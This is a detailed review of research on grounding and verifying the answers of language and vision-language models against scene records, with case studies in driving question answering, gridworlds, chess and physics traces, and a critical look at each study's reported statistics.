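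A separate experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the importance of the record. They gave four language models either raw detection text or the SceneSummary with a short description of the scene. With the SceneSummary, accuracy rose by 20 to 25 percentage points, and the share of answers containing unsupported entities or relations fell by 15 to 25 points. For Qwen-14B, accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, and the share of unsupported answers fell from 25% to 5%. The prompt also shrank from about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 260, so some of the improvement may come from the model having less text to read.

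### More agreement, but few more correct answers

Within the full system, the loop improved agreement with the SceneSummary much more than it improved correctness. It cut the share of answers that conflicted with the SceneSummary from 12.7% to 7.7% and reduced hallucinated-entity mentions by about a quarter. The share of wrong answers fell only from 37.9% to 37.2%.

Fact consistency and hallucinated-entity mentions both compare the answers with the SceneSummary that the verifier enforces, so they measure grounding. Exact match compares the answers with annotations of the scene.

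Of the full system's answers, 92.3% agreed with the record but only 62.8% were marked correct. If fact consistency and exact match cover the same answers, at least 29.5% of all answers, or about four-fifths of the wrong ones, agreed with the record but were marked wrong. Some of these may differ from the expected answer only in wording, since exact match is a strict measure. Others could be correct statements about the record that answer the wrong question, or could repeat mistakes in the record.

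Using the SceneSummary as the reference also complicates comparisons between systems. A vision-language model might correctly identify from the images a cyclist that InfoCoordiBridge failed to record. If every system is scored against the SceneSummary, as the definition of the measure suggests, that true statement counts as a hallucination. A model that receives the SceneSummary has an advantage because its answer is scored against the same list it was given. Part of the 24.2-point fall attributed to the fused record may come from this advantage. The 8.2-point rise in exact match is better evidence that the record helped.

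Hallucinated mentions could also have fallen because the answers became shorter. The revision prompt lets the model delete an unsupported claim instead of correcting it, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many claims the answers contained before and after revision. The system answers every question, so it did not lower the rate by withholding whole answers.

### What the record gets wrong

Liu and colleagues checked the record directly against the annotated objects in NuScenes-QA scenes. An entry counted as correct if its class was right and its box overlapped the real object's box enough. The record had a precision of 87.3% (the share of entries that matched a real object) and a recall of 89.2% (the share of real objects that had a matching entry).

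For every 100 real objects, then, the record contains about 89 and misses about 11. Since the 89 correct entries make up 87.3% of the list, the list has about 102 entries, and about 13 of them match no real object. The same calculation for the unmerged detections shows what fusion changed:

| Per 100 real objects | Found | Missed | Entries that match no real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detections, unmerged | 92.5 | 7.5 | 25.8 |
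| Fused record | 89.2 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

Fusion halves the number of unmatched entries but loses about three real objects. Unmatched entries include duplicates, misclassified objects, misplaced boxes and objects that do not exist. Few of the 13 unmatched entries are likely to be duplicates, because the duplicate rate after fusion is low. A misclassified object counts twice, once as missing and once as unmatched.

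Another of the paper's results suggests that the loss is larger than three. The fused record recovered 74.6% of the objects that BEVFusion alone had missed, compared with 36.5% for the unmerged list. If the unmerged list keeps everything BEVFusion found, its recall of 92.5% implies that BEVFusion finds about 88 of every 100 objects. In that case, fusion recovers about 9 of the missing 12 but must also lose about 8 of the 88, because it ends up with only 89. The software could lose objects by merging two neighbouring ones or assigning the wrong class.

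The paper also reports only 0.1 hallucinated entities per scene for the fused record, which seems to conflict with the 13 unmatched entries per 100 real objects implied by its precision and recall. At that rate, a scene with 30 real objects would have about four unmatched entries. The two figures could describe the same errors only if the average scene contained less than one real object.

The figure of 0.1 probably covers only entities invented by a language model. The results table leaves this measure blank for the unmerged detections, on the grounds that simple merging generates no entities, even though about a fifth of that list matches no real object. A car that a detector reports by mistake therefore doesn't count as a hallucination, though for a passenger asking what is ahead, it is just as false as one a language model made up. It is also harder for the verifier to catch, because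 it has an identifier, a position and a list of contributing sensors.

As a rough guide, an answer that cites one entry at random has a 12.7% chance of citing an unmatched one. If it cites three and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is unmatched rises to about 33%. Answers about driving probably refer mostly to large, nearby objects, which sensors detect more reliably, so the true figures may be lower.

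### A question about a bicycle

The 11 missing objects matter most when the system must decide that something is absent. In one of the paper's case studies, a night scene with poor visibility and pedestrians near the roadside, the user asks, "Is there a bicycle overtaking on the right?" The question is meant to mislead, since the scene supposedly contains no bicycle.

The reproduction of DriveGPT4, a driving model that answers from images, accepts the premise and answers that a bicycle is overtaking. LLaVA, a general vision-language model, cannot confirm that there is a bicycle but suggests slowing slightly and leaving extra room. InfoCoordiBridge answers that the premise is unsupported because the SceneSummary contains vehicles and pedestrians but no bicycle, and advises against avoidance manoeuvres for a "non-existent target".

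This answer depends on the assumption that a bicycle absent from the record does not exist. On average, the record misses about one real object in nine, and a cyclist at night is probably harder to detect than most. If the record missed a real bicycle, the verifier would reject a correct warning about it, and the revision prompt would tell the model to remove the warning. LLaVA's vague answer would then be safer.

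A fair test would therefore need pairs of scenes, one where the bicycle is imaginary and one where it is real but missing from the record. The case study is a single example of the first situation, so it gives no rate for either. It also doesn't isolate the loop's contribution. Liu and colleagues credit the verification step with rejecting the premise, but the published verification prompt doesn't contain the user's question. The verifier could have checked for the bicycle only if the draft mentioned it, and the draft may already have rejected the premise.

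### How much a perfect record would help

If errors in the record cause many of the wrong answers, correcting the record should help much more than the loop did. Two other studies on NuScenes-QA tested this by replacing detected objects with the annotated ones. Qian and colleagues' best model answered 60.4% of questions correctly from detected objects, and the same kind of model reached 84.3% with annotated objects.

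*KLDrive* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different design. Its system also merges several detectors' outputs into a scene graph, but its language model writes a series of queries for ordinary code to run, rather than answering by reading the graph. For "How many cars are in front of the standing pedestrian?", the code finds the standing pedestrian, selects the cars in front and counts them. With the same 7-billion-parameter language model, the system scored 65.04% using its own scene graph and 84.49% using the true one.

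A perfect record thus added 19 to 24 points in these experiments, while InfoCoordiBridge's loop added 0.7. The comparison is loose because the systems and the sets of questions differ, and no real car has a perfect record. It still shows that most of the room for improvement is in the accuracy of the record.

KLDrive also shows that a grounded answer can be wrong. Its queries can return only objects and attributes that are in the graph, so Tian and colleagues describe every answer as grounded in detected facts, yet about 35% of the answers were wrong. With a correct graph, the error rate fell to 15.5%. The remaining errors presumably came mainly from badly chosen queries, and questions involving several objects were harder. With the correct graph, accuracy on counting questions was 85.1% if they required no comparison between objects and 54.5% if they did.

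The same study shows that a small language model can be unreliable at reading a scene graph. When the model answered directly from the graph, without running queries, its overall accuracy was 53.50% in the results table (44.38% in the text), compared with 84.49% for the full method with the true graph. On counting questions, it scored 20.7% without queries and 78.9% with them.

InfoCoordiBridge's verifier has to do the same kind of reading. To check whether three cars are ahead, the language model must interpret coordinates and count entries, and it may be no better at this the second time. Code could more reliably do the first two checks on the verifier's list, which are looking up identifiers and comparing types or positions. Liu and colleagues do not test a verifier made of code, so it is unclear how much of the loop's weakness comes from using a language model as the verifier.

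### Would a different verifier do better?

In a table comparing their system with others, Liu and colleagues say InfoCoordiBridge has an "external verifier", but only the record is external, because the language model judges its own draft.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the choice of verifier with 37 models and nine sets of questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more often the answers a verifier accepted were right, compared with all answers. Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from a verifier from a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

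Part of the reason may be that newer models already check themselves while answering, which leaves fewer errors for a separate self-check to find. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. None of the tasks involved a scene record, which gives a verifier something definite to compare against. Even so, *SAFE* (2026), a study of questions that require several pieces of evidence, warns that a model is especially likely to overlook its own errors about what the evidence supports.

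More rounds of self-checking may not solve this either. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became much worse at recognising correct answers as the rounds went on, so correct answers stayed in the loop, where a revision could spoil them. The process still repaired more answers than it spoiled. InfoCoordiBridge's 0.7-point gain is likewise the difference between repaired and spoiled answers, but the paper gives neither number. It also omits the limit on rounds and the share of drafts that failed every check.

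A useful control would ask the model to revise its answer in a second call without the verifier's verdict. If that also raised exact match by 0.7 points, the gain would come from the extra attempt, not the check. It would also help to know whether the answers released with halved confidence were less accurate. If they were, users could treat the lower confidence as a warning, even though the loop corrected few answers.

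### How much the figures can support

The paper gives no error bars and does not state how many questions the ablation used. This matters most for the smallest difference, a gain of 0.7 points, which on 1,000 questions would be a net change of seven answers. If the loop changed 5% of the answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, about 4,000 questions would be needed to distinguish a 0.7-point gain from chance at the usual 95% level. The full NuScenes-QA test set, with 83,337 questions, would be more than enough, but the experiment with four language models used only a subset. The fall of 24.2 points in hallucinated mentions is much too large to be chance on any test of reasonable size.

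The origin of some questions is also unclear. Liu and colleagues report results on risks and driving decisions for NuScenes-QA, but the original benchmark has only five types of question: whether an object exists, how many there are, what an object is, what its status is, and how objects compare. For Waymo-QA, they do explain how they made the risk and decision questions. A simple rule, such as a short time to collision, determines whether there is a risk, and that label determines the correct action. Decision accuracy on those questions therefore measures agreement with a rule, and a human driver might sometimes choose differently. None of these scores measures whether the evidence was sufficient to answer the question, which *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) assesses separately.

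The 46.9% hallucinated-entity rate reported for "PlanAgent-style", a rival planning system, on NuScenes-QA looks like a misprint. Its rate on Waymo-QA is 18.6%, while every other system does slightly worse on Waymo-QA than on NuScenes-QA, by 1.2 to 2.2 points. PlanAgent-style also has the second-highest fact consistency on NuScenes-QA, 82.4%, which would be strange if almost half of its mentions or answers contained invented objects. A rate of 16.9% would fit both patterns. The paper nevertheless cites 46.9% as evidence that planning alone does not keep answers factual. If the true figure is about 17%, InfoCoordiBridge's 7.4% is still the lowest, but by a much smaller margin.

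Liu and colleagues made the rivals with "-style" in their names by rebuilding each system's main ideas, because the public versions did not fit their input and output format. One of these is called "LLM4Drive-style", but the reference list identifies LLM4Drive as a survey, so it is unclear which system was reproduced.

Reproductions can perform far below the originals. Tian and colleagues attached the answering component from Qian and colleagues' best model to three newer detectors and reported 21% to 25% accuracy. The original combinations had scored 58% to 60%, and a model given no information about the scene had scored 53.4%. The two studies used different selections of questions, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The ablation avoids this problem because it compares versions of one system.

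The language models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The experiment with four models used LLaMA2-13B, Qwen-14B, GLM-4-9B and DeepSeek-14B. For the ablation, the paper says only that all systems used the same open-source family. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested newer models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), the even smaller Qwen3.5-4B averaged 63.5 on a set of driving benchmarks and outscored every specialised driving model in the comparison.

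A newer model would probably make fewer reading mistakes for the verifier to catch, but the record would still have the same 11 missing objects and 13 unmatched entries. A newer model might also be a better verifier, so the loop's effect could grow or shrink.

The loop also takes time. An answer that passes the first check requires four calls to the language model, and each failed check adds a revision and usually another check. With a limit of three rounds, an answer that never passed would need nine calls. Liu and colleagues do not report how long the loop takes, but in their simpler experiment a model with the SceneSummary needed 2.5 to 4.5 seconds per question. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 35 to 63 metres in that time. KLDrive, which is meant for analysis after the drive, took 1.26 seconds per question on a workstation and 57 seconds on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles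 and robots. Liu and colleagues list real-time efficiency as future work, along with longer time spans, stronger formal safety guarantees and compact verifiers trained for the task.

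## Experiments in which the true state is known

In the driving experiments, a wrong answer could come from the sensors, the record or the language model, and the published scores could not fully separate these causes. The software that generates a simulated scene also holds its true state, so researchers can give a model an accurate description of the scene and attribute any error to how the model reads the description or reasons from it.

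*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on gridworlds, chess positions and computer terminal logs, where the true state is known. It applies the unified definition of hallucination, with the environment's true state as the reference world. The experiments don't include a verifier, so the results show which errors there would be for a verifier with an accurate record to catch.

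### How software labels false claims

A gridworld is a map of square cells containing objects such as balls, keys and doors. HalluWorld has 33 gridworld levels with 839 questions. The program running a level stores the position and state of every object, so it can count the visible blue balls, for example. For a question about the future, such as which cells a flood will have closed after three steps, it runs the level's rules forward.

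The 350 chess questions work the same way. In one, the model must say how many white pieces would lose all their defenders after a given white move and black reply. A chess program plays both moves and counts those pieces.

The terminal labels are less certain because a language model decided which answers count as correct. Liu and colleagues recorded an older model, GPT-4o-mini, as it worked on 110 software tasks. They then had GPT-5.4 write 529 questions and reference answers from the commands, outputs and file changes, and rate how answerable each question was. Code does the scoring.

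A label computed by a program is correct only if the program used the same scene that the model sees. In one published gridworld example, the printed map shows 25 blue balls, but the count marked as correct is 14. The level varies with a random seed, so the map and the answers may come from different versions of it.

### Few reading errors, many wrong predictions

The table gives error rates for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, with a medium amount of reasoning before each answer.

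| What the question tests | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is shown (perceptual) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Keeping track of earlier events | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Predicting or explaining effects (causal) | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognising the limits of the evidence | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| Combining several of these | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

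GPT-5.5 almost never misreported the current state when given an accurate description of it, so a verifier that looks up objects, attributes and relations would have had very little to correct. It would have had more to correct with weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini, which got 34.9% of the perceptual gridworld questions wrong. To catch GPT-5.5's causal errors, a verifier would need the rules of the environment and a way to run them forward, because a record of the current state doesn't include what happens next.

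The difference between 0.4% and 25.3% may be partly due to the format in which models saw each level. The perceptual levels were shown as a list of objects or a map made of text characters. All nine causal levels used a third format, which adds a history of earlier observations. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1% with the list, 3.1% with the map and 21.3% with the history. Because the type of question and the format changed together, the results don't show how much each contributed to the higher error rate.

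More reasoning did not help with the causal questions. GPT-5.5 got 24.5% of them wrong with reasoning switched off and 24.7% at the high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the maximum setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states.

That cannot be true of all prediction, because reasoning cut GPT-5.5's overall error rate in chess from 48.3% to 0.3%. In the terminal tests, the rate fell from 13.6% to 3.4% at the high setting. Reasoning may have helped more in chess than in the gridworld because the rules of chess are fixed and familiar, while the gridworld levels have invented rules that the model must sometimes infer. In two pairs of levels with the same layout, for example, a gate stays open permanently in one level of each pair but locks again in the other when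 the key is removed.

The terminal questions about limited evidence were the hardest for 11 of the 13 models. Liu and colleagues interpret this as models failing to answer "cannot determine". But the correct answer in both of their published examples is "contradicted", so the category also tests whether a model notices a conflict in the log.

The low gridworld rates also depend on when the questions are asked. In a separate experiment, another model walked through the levels, and GPT-5.5 answered questions about states along the way. Its error rate was 40.7% when it saw each state in isolation and 27.4% when it also had the history of moves and observations. All models erred more often later in the walks, mostly in levels with many rooms.

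### A correct board beside an incorrect record

The chess tests include a small experiment on incorrect records. A position can be written as a diagram or as a FEN string, a standard one-line record of where each piece stands. Liu and colleagues showed models the correct diagram together with a FEN string in which two pieces had swapped places, and treated the diagram as the truth.

GPT-5.5 mostly relied on the diagram, but a faulty record could still mislead it even when the diagram showed the true position. Its error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, or from about one wrong answer to fourteen. On causal questions, it rose from 1% to 9%. A system that answers only from its record cannot check that record against a diagram.

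Liu and colleagues also argue that models rely too much on written testimony. Their most striking example is a level in which Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without one (28.4%). Across all fifteen models, however, the accurate notice lowered the error rate on that level for eight, raised it for five and made no difference for two.

### Right answers from a false description

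HalluWorld scores only the answer, so a model that misdescribes a scene but answers correctly still gets full marks. Bourigault's *World Models in Words* is designed to expose such cases. It requires the model to write its initial state, transition, resulting state and answer as a typed trace, a set of labelled fields that code can read.

The benchmark contains 200 synthetic scenarios from 17 families of physics problem, including friction, pulleys, circuits and lenses. Each scenario has a diagram, a correct answer and a validated trace. Another 194 items come from existing benchmarks.

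As a made-up example from the friction family, suppose a diagram shows a 2 kg crate at rest on a level floor. A person pushes it to the right with a force of 10 newtons, and friction opposes the push with 4 newtons. How fast is the crate moving after two seconds? A good trace would be:

```
initial state:    crate, 2 kg, at rest, on the floor
                  push 10 N right, friction 4 N left
transition:       Newton's second law: net force 6 N right,
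                  so the crate accelerates rightward at 3 m/s²
resulting state:  speed 6 m/s to the right
answer:           6 m/s
```

The verifier first checks the format and stops if that check fails. It then checks the initial state and the transition. The table shows the crate's trace with one fault introduced at a time.

| Fault | Check that should catch it | Does it need gold data? |
|---|---|---|
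| The list of forces is missing | Required fields | No |
| Friction acts on a "trolley" that the trace never lists | Forces and relations refer to listed objects | No |
| The crate is both on the floor and below it | Contradictory relations | No |
| The mass is −2 kg | Plausible range for each quantity | No |
| Gravity points upward | Direction of known forces | No |
| The mass is 3 kg | Match with the true value, within 1% | Yes |
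| The rule is Ohm's law | Keywords expected for the problem family | Only the family |
| The net force points right, but the crate accelerates leftward | Agreement between force and acceleration | No |
| The crate accelerates rightward, but the result has it moving left | Agreement between transition and result | No |
| The initial state contains the phrase "final state" | Words that suggest a reversed order | No |
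| The answer is 9 m/s | Match with the correct answer | Yes |

A deployed system could run most of these checks, but they test only whether the trace agrees with itself and with basic physics. They would miss the incorrect 3 kg mass, because the resulting acceleration of 2 m/s² and final speed of 4 m/s would be correct for a 3 kg crate. Detecting the error requires knowing the crate's true mass.

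Now suppose the model writes 3 kg and a resulting speed of 4 m/s but still answers 6 m/s. The answer is right, but the description is wrong and contradicts it. Bourigault's code compares numerical answers with the resulting state, but it flags a mismatch only if they differ by a factor of more than 100. Without the true mass, it would pass this trace.

The direction check is also crude. It treats words such as "rightward" and "accelerates" as signs of positive motion and "leftward" and "decelerates" as signs of negative motion, so the phrase "accelerates leftward" contains one of each. To catch more errors, Bourigault also tests an ensemble that adds Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge and flags a trace if either the judge or the code does.

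### How often the description was invalid

Bourigault tested seven vision-language models. The last column gives the share of correct answers whose traces failed verification.

| Model | Correct answers | Valid initial states | Valid transitions | Invalid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 81% | 68% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 77% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 68% | 49% | 31% |
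| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 65% | 47% | 33% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 63% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 55% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 46% | 30% | 42% |

Models that answered more questions correctly also had fewer invalid traces behind their correct answers. Still, nearly one in five of Claude Opus 4.7's correct answers came with an invalid trace. A user or planning program that relies on such a trace would receive false information. An invalid trace does not prove that the model reasoned badly, however, because the written steps may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

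To test the verifier, two people with a background in introductory physics labelled 400 traces without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 84% of the errors it flagged, and it caught 78% of the errors they found. It did best on contradictions between the trace and the answer (93% and 89%) and worst on units and scale (72% and 64%). If the overall rates held among correct answers, missed errors would slightly outnumber false alarms, and the true figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be about 45% instead of 42%. The rates may not hold, because the sample deliberately included extra examples of rare errors.

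The choice of verifier matters much more. On 776 traces from the four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), the code alone assigned 120 error labels, so it flagged at most 15% of the traces, while the ensemble assigned 813. On the synthetic diagrams, the ensemble passed only 36.3% of traces although 79.1% of answers were correct, so it rejected the traces for at least 54% of the correct answers.

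The main results match neither version. For the same four models, about 26% of correct answers have invalid traces, but 46% of transitions are counted as not valid, far more than the code alone could have flagged. The range of 18% to 42% is therefore good evidence that the problem is common, but the numbers would be very different with a stricter or looser verifier.

### What the verdicts did for a small model

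Bourigault then used the verifier to improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weakest of the seven models, in several ways. In the feedback condition, the model received the verifier's objections and revised its trace once. In the two reranking conditions, the model generated eight traces and the system released the one with the highest score. One condition used the score from the code alone, and the other used the score from the code and the language-model judge together.

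The last method, preference training, changes the model itself. Bourigault made 3,200 pairs by copying valid traces and introducing one error into each copy, such as a reversed force or a wrong unit. Bourigault then trained the model on 1,920 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. This made the valid versions more probable and the faulty ones less probable. The trained model needs no verifier when it answers.

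The final column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Method | Correct answers | Invalid traces among correct answers | Correct answers with a valid trace, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace with no intervention | 42% | 42% | 24% |
| Feedback and one revision | 44% | 37% | 28% |
| Best of eight, scored by code | 43% | 34% | 28% |
| Best of eight, scored by code and judge | 44% | 30% | 31% |
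| Preference training | 44% | 25% | 33% |

The descriptions improved much more than the answers. Preference training raised the share of questions with both a correct answer and a valid trace by about nine percentage points, but the share with a correct answer rose by only two points, or about five of the 244 questions used for this model.

Bourigault reports that every 95% confidence interval is at most ±2.5 points. Given that margin, the change in correct answers could be due to chance, but all four drops in invalid traces look real, although the drop from feedback is close to the margin.

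But intervals that narrow are hard to reconcile with the number of questions. For a score of 42% on 244 questions, the usual formula gives a margin of about 6 points either side, and a margin of 2.5 points would require about 1,500 questions. The margin for invalid traces is wider, at about 10 points, because those figures cover only the 100 or so questions that the model answered correctly. If the conditions are treated as separate samples, the fall in invalid traces from 42% to 25% after preference training is still larger than chance would easily produce, with an interval of roughly 4 to 30 points. The falls to 37%, 34% and 30% are not clearly distinguishable from no change. Comparing results question by question would be more sensitive, since every method was tested on the same questions, but the published totals do not allow this.

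Another problem with reranking is that the verifier both chooses the trace and helps to grade it. If a system picks whichever of eight traces the verifier scores highest, the verifier's pass rate will rise even if some of the chosen traces contain errors it cannot detect. Human labels for the selected traces would show how much of the improvement is real. Preference training is less exposed to this problem because the model learned from errors of known type. The trained model preferred the valid trace in 79% of pairs with types of error absent from training, up from 58%, and in 71% of pairs with errors that models had made naturally.

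Asking for a trace seems to matter more than checking it. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 73.2% of questions correctly when it wrote a trace and 31.4% when the prompt allowed only an answer. Similarly, in InfoCoordiBridge, the record and the staged prompts contributed much more than the verification loop.

### Why the true state lowered some scores

To find out where models go wrong, Bourigault gave them the true initial state and, in a further test, the true transition. The true state should help a model whose main weakness is reading the diagram, while the transition should help more if the model struggles with the physics. The next table shows the models' ordinary scores with the published differences applied.

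| Model | Own state and transition | With true state | With true transition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 65% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 58% | 88% |

The three weaker models behaved as expected, and the transition helped them most. But Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did worse with the true state than with their own reading of the image. Bourigault's explanation is that strong models have learned to compensate for their reading errors with internal consistency checks, and that a state in an unfamiliar format disrupts those checks.

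If that explanation is right, the weakest model in the study outscores the strongest by 34 points when the state and the transition are both supplied, which would be a very odd ranking. A flaw in the test seems at least as likely as a subtle weakness in Claude Opus 4.7.

The prompt is one possible explanation. According to the main text, a model that received the true state still wrote out the transition and the result, but the prompt in the appendix contains only an instruction to determine the answer from the information provided. If the appendix is right, the test added the true state but removed the written steps, which had raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by about 42 points. The result should then be compared with the model's answer-only score of 31.4%, and the true state would have raised accuracy by about 36 points.

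This does not explain the further drop when the transition was added, since neither prompt would have included written steps. The appendix describes the supplied information as the state "or" the transition, so the last prompt may have left out the state. The model may also have answered in a format that the scoring code could not read. The gold states could omit something visible in the image, which would hurt a model that reads images well. Chance may also contribute, because the first drop, of nine points, is about as large as the margin of error for 194 questions.

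Two further runs would test Bourigault's explanation. In one, the model would receive the true state and still write a full trace. In the other, it would receive its own reading of the image, rewritten in the format of the true state. If the format disrupts strong models, the second run should lower their scores too.

Another experiment shows that models do use the state they receive. When Bourigault changed one variable in a gold trace, for instance by reversing a force, the closed models changed their answers in 84.1% of cases. An error in a supplied record would probably change their answers just as readily.

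### Training a model to mention fewer things that are not there

Preference training limits verification to a single period of training instead of requiring it for each answer. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to photographs, for which nobody supplies a true state during training. Its method uses a scene graph that describes the model's response instead of the scene.

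LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, first describes a photograph. A parser turns the description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors then look for each object in the image, and the system accepts a label only if they agree. Two larger vision-language models examine the disputed objects, along with the attributes and relations of confirmed ones. LLaVA uses the results to correct its description and add missing detail, and the new description goes through the checks again. If the description fails too many times, the system discards the example.

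Each surviving description forms a pair with the faulty original, and DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected version. The 7-billion-parameter model (7B) trained on about 5,200 pairs and the 13-billion-parameter model (13B) on about 4,600. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4o rated the corrected description better in 87.1% and the original better in 11.3%, so about one pair in nine may have trained the model to prefer the worse description.

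The first two rows below use human annotations of the test images as the reference. The last row is the score on MME, a broad test of perception and recognition.

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with at least one invented object | 51.4% | 12.2% | 50.4% | 11.3% |
| Share of real objects mentioned | 50.5% | 40.8% | 51.3% | 40.4% |
| Accuracy on questions about objects, attributes and relations | 78.8% | 82.3% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
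| General perception score (MME) | 1,455.7 | 1,491.1 | 1,528.0 | 1,363.6 |

Invented objects became much rarer, but both models also mentioned about a fifth fewer real objects. Mentioning fewer objects explains only part of the drop in invented ones. On the benchmark that measured coverage, the share of the 7B model's object mentions that were false fell from 7.1% to 3.3%. Together with the lower coverage, this implies about 19% fewer true mentions and 64% fewer false ones, so training worked much like a filter on the model's claims.

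Training on more pairs made the 7B model invent fewer objects but also mention fewer real ones. With 600 pairs, it mentioned 48.3% of the real objects, and 38.6% of its descriptions contained an invented one. With 10,900 pairs, those figures fell to 37.8% and 10.6%. Nearly all of the reduction in invented objects had come by 5,200 pairs, and further training mainly reduced how many real objects the model mentioned.

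The effect on general accuracy depended on the model. The 7B model's MME score rose by 2%, while the 13B model's fell by 11%, with its score for reading text dropping from 132.5 to 72.5. Lim and colleagues suggest that the larger model became too conservative on questions that require outside knowledge. The 13B model also did slightly worse on another hallucination test, where its share of poor responses rose from 54% to 58%.

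Lim and colleagues also used their verifier without training the model, to correct each description after the model had written it. This lowered the share of the 7B model's descriptions with an invented object to 40.2%, while training lowered it to 12.2%. For the 13B model, the figures were 25.4% with correction and 11.3% with training. The researchers do not report how many real objects the corrected descriptions mentioned, so training may have done better partly because the trained models' descriptions mentioned fewer objects.

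### Rewarding correct answers that point to the evidence

In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a model by reinforcement learning, using scores from a verifier called Argos as rewards. Attempts with higher rewards become more probable. The model gives image coordinates for the objects it mentions while reasoning, and other models check whether each point lies on the named object, without using a stored record of the scene.

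Argos chooses suitable scoring tools for each question. One compares the answer with the known correct answer. For grounding, a detector finds the named object, a second model traces its outline, and the score is the share of points that fall inside the right outlines. Another model estimates how well the reasoning supports the answer. With the published weights, the reward is:

```
wrong answer:    reward = 0
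correct answer:  reward = (1 + grounding + 0.1 × reasoning) / 2.1
```

If the reasoning score is 0.8, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.99 when all its points are right and 0.51 when none are. A wrong answer gets no reward, however well its points match the image. The grounding score depends on a detector's output, though, so the model is rewarded for repeating the detector's mistakes.

Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 85,000 examples of grounded reasoning, which they had also filtered with Argos. Only about 3.1% of the generated reasoning traces were usable. After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 49.7% on HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to provoke visual hallucination, and from 85.2% to 86.4% on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model can reject subtly wrong captions. On CounterCurate, which mostly tests whether a model can tell left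 from right and above from below, it rose from 61.4% to 85.3%. General accuracy also improved, with scores on four tests of visual and spatial reasoning rising by 1.2 to 4.7 points.

These gains come from both the examples and the rewards. In a smaller experiment with about 1,500 training questions, Tan and colleagues started from the same partly trained model and varied only the reward. The first three benchmarks in the table test hallucination, and the others test visual and spatial reasoning.

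| Benchmark | Reward for correct answers only | Grounding added | Grounding and reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 48.0% | 48.7% | 49.1% |
| SugarCrepe | 86.7% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| CounterCurate | 82.5% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| BLINK | 55.8% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| MindCube | 36.3% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| CV-Bench | 77.5% | 76.9% | 79.5% |

The extra rewards helped slightly on five of the six benchmarks. The average gain, including two tests of household task planning, was about one point, of which the grounding reward alone accounted for 0.2. The 1.1-point gain on HallusionBench is about twelve of 1,129 answers and could be chance. The 1.3-point gain on SugarCrepe is more reliable because that benchmark has 7,512 questions, but each version was trained only once, so some doubt remains.

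In another small comparison, Tan and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy during training. When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, its pointing accuracy dropped rapidly, even though earlier training had taught it to ground its reasoning. It also became less accurate on a separate set of 1,500 questions. With the full Argos reward, the model kept pointing to the right objects.

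## Checking each reasoning step instead of the final answer

Argos scored a model's work only after the model finished. A verifier can also check the work while the model is still reasoning, to catch false statements before later steps rely on them.

In the street scene, a model might reason that a van is ahead, that the van is moving slowly, that a pedestrian is near the crossing, and that the car should therefore slow down. The first three steps are claims about the scene, which a verifier can compare with a reference. The fourth is an inference, so the verifier must check whether it follows from the other three. If a step fails its check, the system can replace it or send the model an error message identifying the failed step.

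Four recent systems check each reasoning step, using different references. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) checks each step against the image. *Probing the Effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Jha, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) presents ViSA, which uses imagined views of the scene. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) and *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translate text into a formal state or into logic.

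| System | What it checks | Reference | Checker | Explicit record of a scene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | Each line of reasoning | The image | Vision-language model | No |
| ViSA | Two to four claims per imagined view | Pictures from a video generator | Vision-language model | No |
| VeryTrace | Each operation in a translated trace | State and constraints taken from the problem text | Code and language model | Yes, in its planning tests |
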